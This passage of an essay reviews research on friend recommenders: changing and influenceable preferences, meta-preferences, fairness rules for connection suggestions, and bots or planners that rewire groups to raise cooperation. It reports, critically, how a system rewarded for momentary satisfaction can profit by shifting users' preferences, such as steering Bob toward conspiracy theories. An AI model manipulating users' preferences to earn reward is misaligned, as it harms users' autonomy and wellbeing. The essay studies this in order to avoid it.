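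We also have little reason to think the path someone would have taken anyway is a good one. If a lonely man is drifting towards an online gambling forum, a suggestion that leads him to join a choir takes him a long way from that path. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes. That is tolerable if a person reviews the flags, but a serious problem if the software automatically avoids every suggestion that triggers a flag.

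### Earlier and later selves

A second approach is to choose which version of the user should judge. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of doing this, including the standard of natural change. Even assuming that designers know exactly what every version of a person wants and how each action would change her, they find a serious problem with every option.

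| Whose preferences the system serves | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Nothing counts against changing her, as long as she approves afterwards |
| Those she has at the start | The system can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot aim to improve on that path |
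| Hers at each moment, provided they change exactly as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers at the next moment only | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Those of every version of her, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often no action qualifies |

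An example from the paper illustrates the first objection. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would enjoy them if he came to believe in them. A system that serves Bob's preferences at each moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so it is ahead from the third showing onwards. A recommender that introduced Bob to a group of conspiracy theorists could take the same initial loss and then gain points for years without suggesting anything further.

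Serving a person's original preferences can also go wrong, as in a case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition. A people recommender could do much the same by surrounding someone with poets because of a wish he expressed at 19.

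The last standard in the table, which the researchers propose themselves, allows the system to influence a person only if no version of that person would rather have had no system. Among the actions that pass this test, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Suggesting the climbers fails because today's Ana rates them 4 and no suggestions 5. Suggesting the chess players fails because an Ana who had become a climber would rate them 3 and no suggestions 4. The system would therefore have to leave her alone, even though each of the four versions of Ana prefers one group or the other to no suggestions by at least a point, and today's Ana would welcome the chess players.

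Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful, because even without a theory that settles every case, people manage to help friends whose wishes change. But a friend who urges Derek to write poetry can notice that he is miserable and stop, while a friend recommender may record only that he has accepted friend suggestions for six more poets.

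### Asking people how they want to change

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call meta-preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. In a paper by Ashton and Franklin, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on so many dishes. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would change his preferences a great deal, and he would welcome the change. A system couldn't learn that he would welcome it from his present taste or from the taste he would develop without help.

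Ashton and Franklin add that people care how a change comes about. Ana might be happy to become a climber by trying it with friends, but unhappy to learn that a company had filled her suggestions with climbers because climbers click on more advertisements. They propose that a recommender should tell the user how a suggestion is likely to change her and ask whether she agrees. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

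A modest version of this would be easy to build for friend suggestions. The service could ask Ana which interests she would like to develop and which groups she would like to know better. Explaining the effect of a particular suggestion would be much harder. Researchers can barely detect the average effect of following a news outlet on thousands of people's opinions, so a company could hardly tell Ana how a single friendship with Chloe would affect her.

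Meta-preferences are also open to influence. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change how a user wants to change, and then get her sincere consent. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily software could shift them. Friends seem a likely influence, because people often get their idea of who they want to become from the people around them. If the system asked a user how she wants to change before showing its first suggestions, and kept her answer for comparison, such a shift would be easier to notice. As in Derek's case, the comparison would not settle whether the earlier or later answer should count.

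### Other people in the network

All of these standards concern one person and the system that influences her, but a tie also involves a second person. Even if Ana wants to become a climber, Chloe hasn't agreed to help make her one. Confirming a friend request gives Chloe a say in the tie, but not in whether the software recommended her to Ana. On a service with one-way follows, she may have no say at all.

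Friend suggestions also affect people outside the ties they create. If Chloe has time for only two friends and accepts Ana, she may lose touch with Dev, who never saw the suggestion or agreed to it. If a new contact helps Ana get a job, another applicant doesn't get it. The psychiatrist's patients who appeared in each other's friend suggestions learned something about one another before any of them had responded.

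People can also agree to each new tie and end up with a network that few of them wanted. In the earlier example of six friends and a plan to close their high street to cars, both people in the new friendship agreed to it, and the group split into two camps. Everyone may prefer a friend who agrees with her and still regret living in a divided town. Asking each user about her own ties would not reveal that regret, so a company would also have to ask users what kind of network they want to belong to.

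Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that their framework could represent the changing preferences of a group. The group would first have to combine its members' wishes, which is difficult even when those wishes stay fixed. Giving every affected person a veto would protect Dev but rule out nearly every new friendship, because almost any friendship takes some time or attention away from someone else.

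### Weak ties and balanced exposure

A company can avoid part of this problem by choosing a narrower goal and designing its suggestions to serve it. For instance, LinkedIn's experiments suggest that favouring moderately weak ties would help people change jobs. That is a good reason to favour them on a service people join to find work, but a much poorer one on a service for keeping up with friends, where a tie fails if it never leads to a conversation, even if it leads to a job application.

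Another common goal is to give different groups a fair share of the suggestions. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated a network of 1,000 members to test how rules with this goal work over time. Three of the four authors had worked on the problem at LinkedIn. In the simulation, 65 percent of members belonged to a majority group, and they started with 30 percent more connections on average than the other members. Each list contained 20 suggestions. People were more likely to connect if they had larger networks, shared contacts or similar characteristics, and those with larger networks received suggestions more often.

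Without any rule, the majority's lead grew from 30 to 60 percent over 2,500 steps, although the software never used group membership in its scores. The researchers then required that the average member of each group get equal exposure, with places near the top of the list counting for more. By that measure, the rule worked immediately, cutting the majority's share of exposure from 75.5 to 66.3 percent, close to its 65 percent share of the population.

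Yet the gap in connections kept widening, though more slowly, so a company that monitored only exposure would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. By the end, minority members had on average about two more connections than they would have had without the rule, and the median gain was one. Majority members were still more likely to connect with the people they saw and still received suggestions more often.

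A stricter rule equalised the chance of gaining a connection by appearing in somebody's suggestions. Under this rule, majority members made up 65.4 percent of the people whom users connected with, almost exactly their share of the population. But the rule did not change who was viewing the suggestions. Counting both people in each new tie, the majority's share was 68.7 percent, which implies that about 72 percent of the users who made these connections belonged to the majority.

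Akpinar and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler model in which each newcomer receives suggestions until she makes exactly one tie. If r is the minority's share of the population, and p₀ and p₁ measure how strongly the majority and the minority favour their own members, then equal exposure leads to a long-run minority share of all tie ends of

α = ½ × [1 + r × rp₁ / (1 − r − p₁ + 2rp₁) − (1 − r) × (1 − r)p₀ / (r + p₀ − 2rp₀)]

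Suppose r is 0.35 and both groups accept their own members 64 percent of the time and others 36 percent of the time, a preference of about 1.8. Of every 100 newcomers, 35 belong to the minority, but only about 32 of the 100 connect to a minority member. The formula gives a minority share of 33.6 percent. Without the rule, the share in this model would be about 32.5 percent.

| | Minority's share of tie ends | Majority's lead in ties per person |
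|---|---|---|
| No rule | 32.5% | 12% |
| Equal exposure | 33.6% | 6% |
| Equal average networks | 35% | 0% |

To reach the last row, the system would have to keep adjusting its suggestions as the network changed, so that 35 of every 100 newcomers connected to a minority member. It could do this by never suggesting anyone from the other group, but that would separate the groups completely. The researchers reject that option and describe a dynamic rule that still allows ties between groups.

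These results depend on assumptions that the researchers say companies should check. For example, people with very large networks might stop looking at suggestions and wait for others to invite them. Greater exposure could also hurt a group if other users discriminate against it. And equal average network size may not be the right goal, since some people want a few close friends and would gain nothing from having as many connections as people who collect contacts.

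A rule that equalises the benefits of suggestions has a different weakness: a company can satisfy it by making suggestions less helpful. In the earlier example, suggestions helped nurses more than engineers. Cutting the nurses' benefit to the engineers' level would make the groups equal but help nobody. Li and Zou therefore add a minimum benefit to their fairness software, which counts any group below that minimum as a failure, even if every other group does equally badly.

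### Limiting how far suggestions shift people

A company could also train a recommender to avoid large shifts in users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2022 by rewarding the recommender for an item's value to the user at the time, to the user as she had been at the start, and to the user as she would have become with random recommendations. The three values counted equally.

| How the researchers valued the items users chose | Long-term recommender without the penalty | With the penalty | With the penalty, trained on a learned model of users |
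|---|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| By users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| By the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The penalised recommender chose items that all three versions of the user valued. The last column matters most in practice, because a company can't observe its users' preferences directly. In that test, the software used only past choices to learn how preferences change, and it did almost as well as when it trained on the simulated users.

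Engagement fell by about 30 percent, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would. The learned model also depended on an assumption about how users' choices reflect their preferences. A somewhat wrong assumption did little harm in the researchers' tests, but a company couldn't check the model's estimates in the same way, because nobody knows real people's true preferences.

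The method recommends items and has not been tried on friend suggestions, where it would have to predict both what Chloe will post over the next few years and how Ana will respond. A more manageable precaution would be to try each version of the recommender on a random group and survey people's interests before releasing it to everybody. That would measure the shifts in interests, but the company would still have to decide which were acceptable.

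### Rewiring groups on purpose

In laboratory games, researchers have used software to change a group's ties and thereby its behaviour. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) recruited people online and placed them in networks of 16. Each player started with a dollar. In each of 30 rounds, a player could either cooperate with all their neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defect and pay nothing. A few randomly chosen pairs could then make or break a tie, with each player knowing how the other had just behaved.

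In most conditions, the researchers also gave each player a tie to a bot, a simple program. Some bots offered the player an extra chance to change a tie with another human, and the player could refuse. The bots differed in which changes they offered. The table gives averages across eight groups in each condition.

| What the bots offered | Players cooperating at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
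| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A tie to make or break with a random player | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| The chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary friend suggestion, since those bots introduced people to cooperative players, but cooperation collapsed. One reason is that a player could form a tie without the other person's agreement, even if only the player who accepted the introduction benefited. A cooperator with five neighbours paid 25 cents a round. If a defector accepted an introduction to her, she paid 30 cents and got nothing back from the new neighbour.

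Dropping defectors protected cooperators from this and let them form clusters. Bots that only cooperated, or that copied their neighbour's last move, made no meaningful difference. Much of the benefit also came from having more chances to change ties, since even random offers stopped the usual decline.

In another eight groups, a single bot with five ties first suggested that players drop defectors. Once a player had only cooperative neighbours, the bot suggested adding more cooperators. This mixed strategy also increased cooperation. By the later rounds, the bot was making introductions more than half the time, so introductions, which had failed when used from the start, were useful once players' neighbours were cooperative.

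In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used simulations to train software to develop its own strategy for recommending which ties a group should make or break. They then tested this "social planner" on 208 people in 13 groups, who played for real money. These groups finished with an average cooperation rate of 77.7 percent, compared with 42.8 percent among 176 people in 11 groups whose ties could not change.

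The planner learned to move defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods rather than isolate them, and they tended to start cooperating there. Neighbourhood size may explain why this worked when the bots that introduced people to cooperators failed. Shirado and Christakis found that players cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did, and less when they had more neighbours. Their bots kept adding ties, while the planner could also remove them. The comparison with fixed networks probably overstates the planner's benefit, because random chances to change ties had already kept cooperation at 68 percent in the earlier experiment.

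Players may cooperate more because it is more worthwhile among people who return the favour, rather than because they have become more generous. They might defect again in a different group. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also simulated pairs of learning programs and found that the freedom to break ties did not lead them to cooperate when neither had a built-in tendency to do so.

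Unlike Facebook users, the players in these games were anonymous, knew little about each other except how they had behaved, and stayed for less than half an hour. Most players in the first experiment did not know that some of their neighbours were bots or that bots were choosing the offers. When the researchers told another set of players this, the strategy of dropping defectors still worked, which suggests that such a system would not need to operate in secret.

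### Who sets the goal

In both experiments, the researchers decided that the groups should cooperate. Few people would object to that in a game where cooperation makes everyone richer, but outside the laboratory cooperation can do harm, as when companies fix prices. Tightly knit groups can also become intolerant, and Shirado and Christakis warn that bots that create many closed triangles could encourage groupthink and echo chambers. Not everyone benefits equally, either. A defector whom everyone has dropped is worse off, and on a real platform the software might have wrongly identified him as a defector.

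In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a different goal. They trained a planner to maximise the players' total earnings by allocating resources among them. The researchers chose that goal, but they also studied the planner's policy and built a simpler version that they could explain. It performed about as well and was more popular with the players. People can hardly object to a policy that nobody can describe to them, so it would be useful to require this kind of explanation for friend suggestions too.

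A platform could also let its users decide. *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2023) describes an attempt to train software to design an economic system that groups of people would measurably prefer. It notes that people's views differ widely, so it is unclear whose preferences the software should follow. On a social network, earlier suggestions may have affected those views and even which users remain to vote. If chess players left because the service introduced them only to climbers, a vote among the remaining users would favour climbers. Including former users and people who never joined would reduce this bias but not remove it.

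In practice, companies set the goal of most people recommenders, and the published systems are mainly designed to increase accepted suggestions, clicks and continued use. Companies could at least state the goal, so that outsiders could check whether a change to the suggestions helped meet it.

Governments can also rule out some suggestions. In Britain, Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* recommends ways for online services to meet their legal duties on illegal content, including child sexual abuse. The first draft advised platforms not to show children lists of suggested friends and not to let children appear in other users' connection lists, according to the engineering institution IET's *Ofcom unveils new rules to protect children online*. This advice applies whether or not a child would have accepted the suggestion or been pleased with it later.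 Ofcom has since revised the codes, and it sent further draft amendments to the government on 16 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Defaults protections for minors in Office of Communications updated Illegal Content Codes*.
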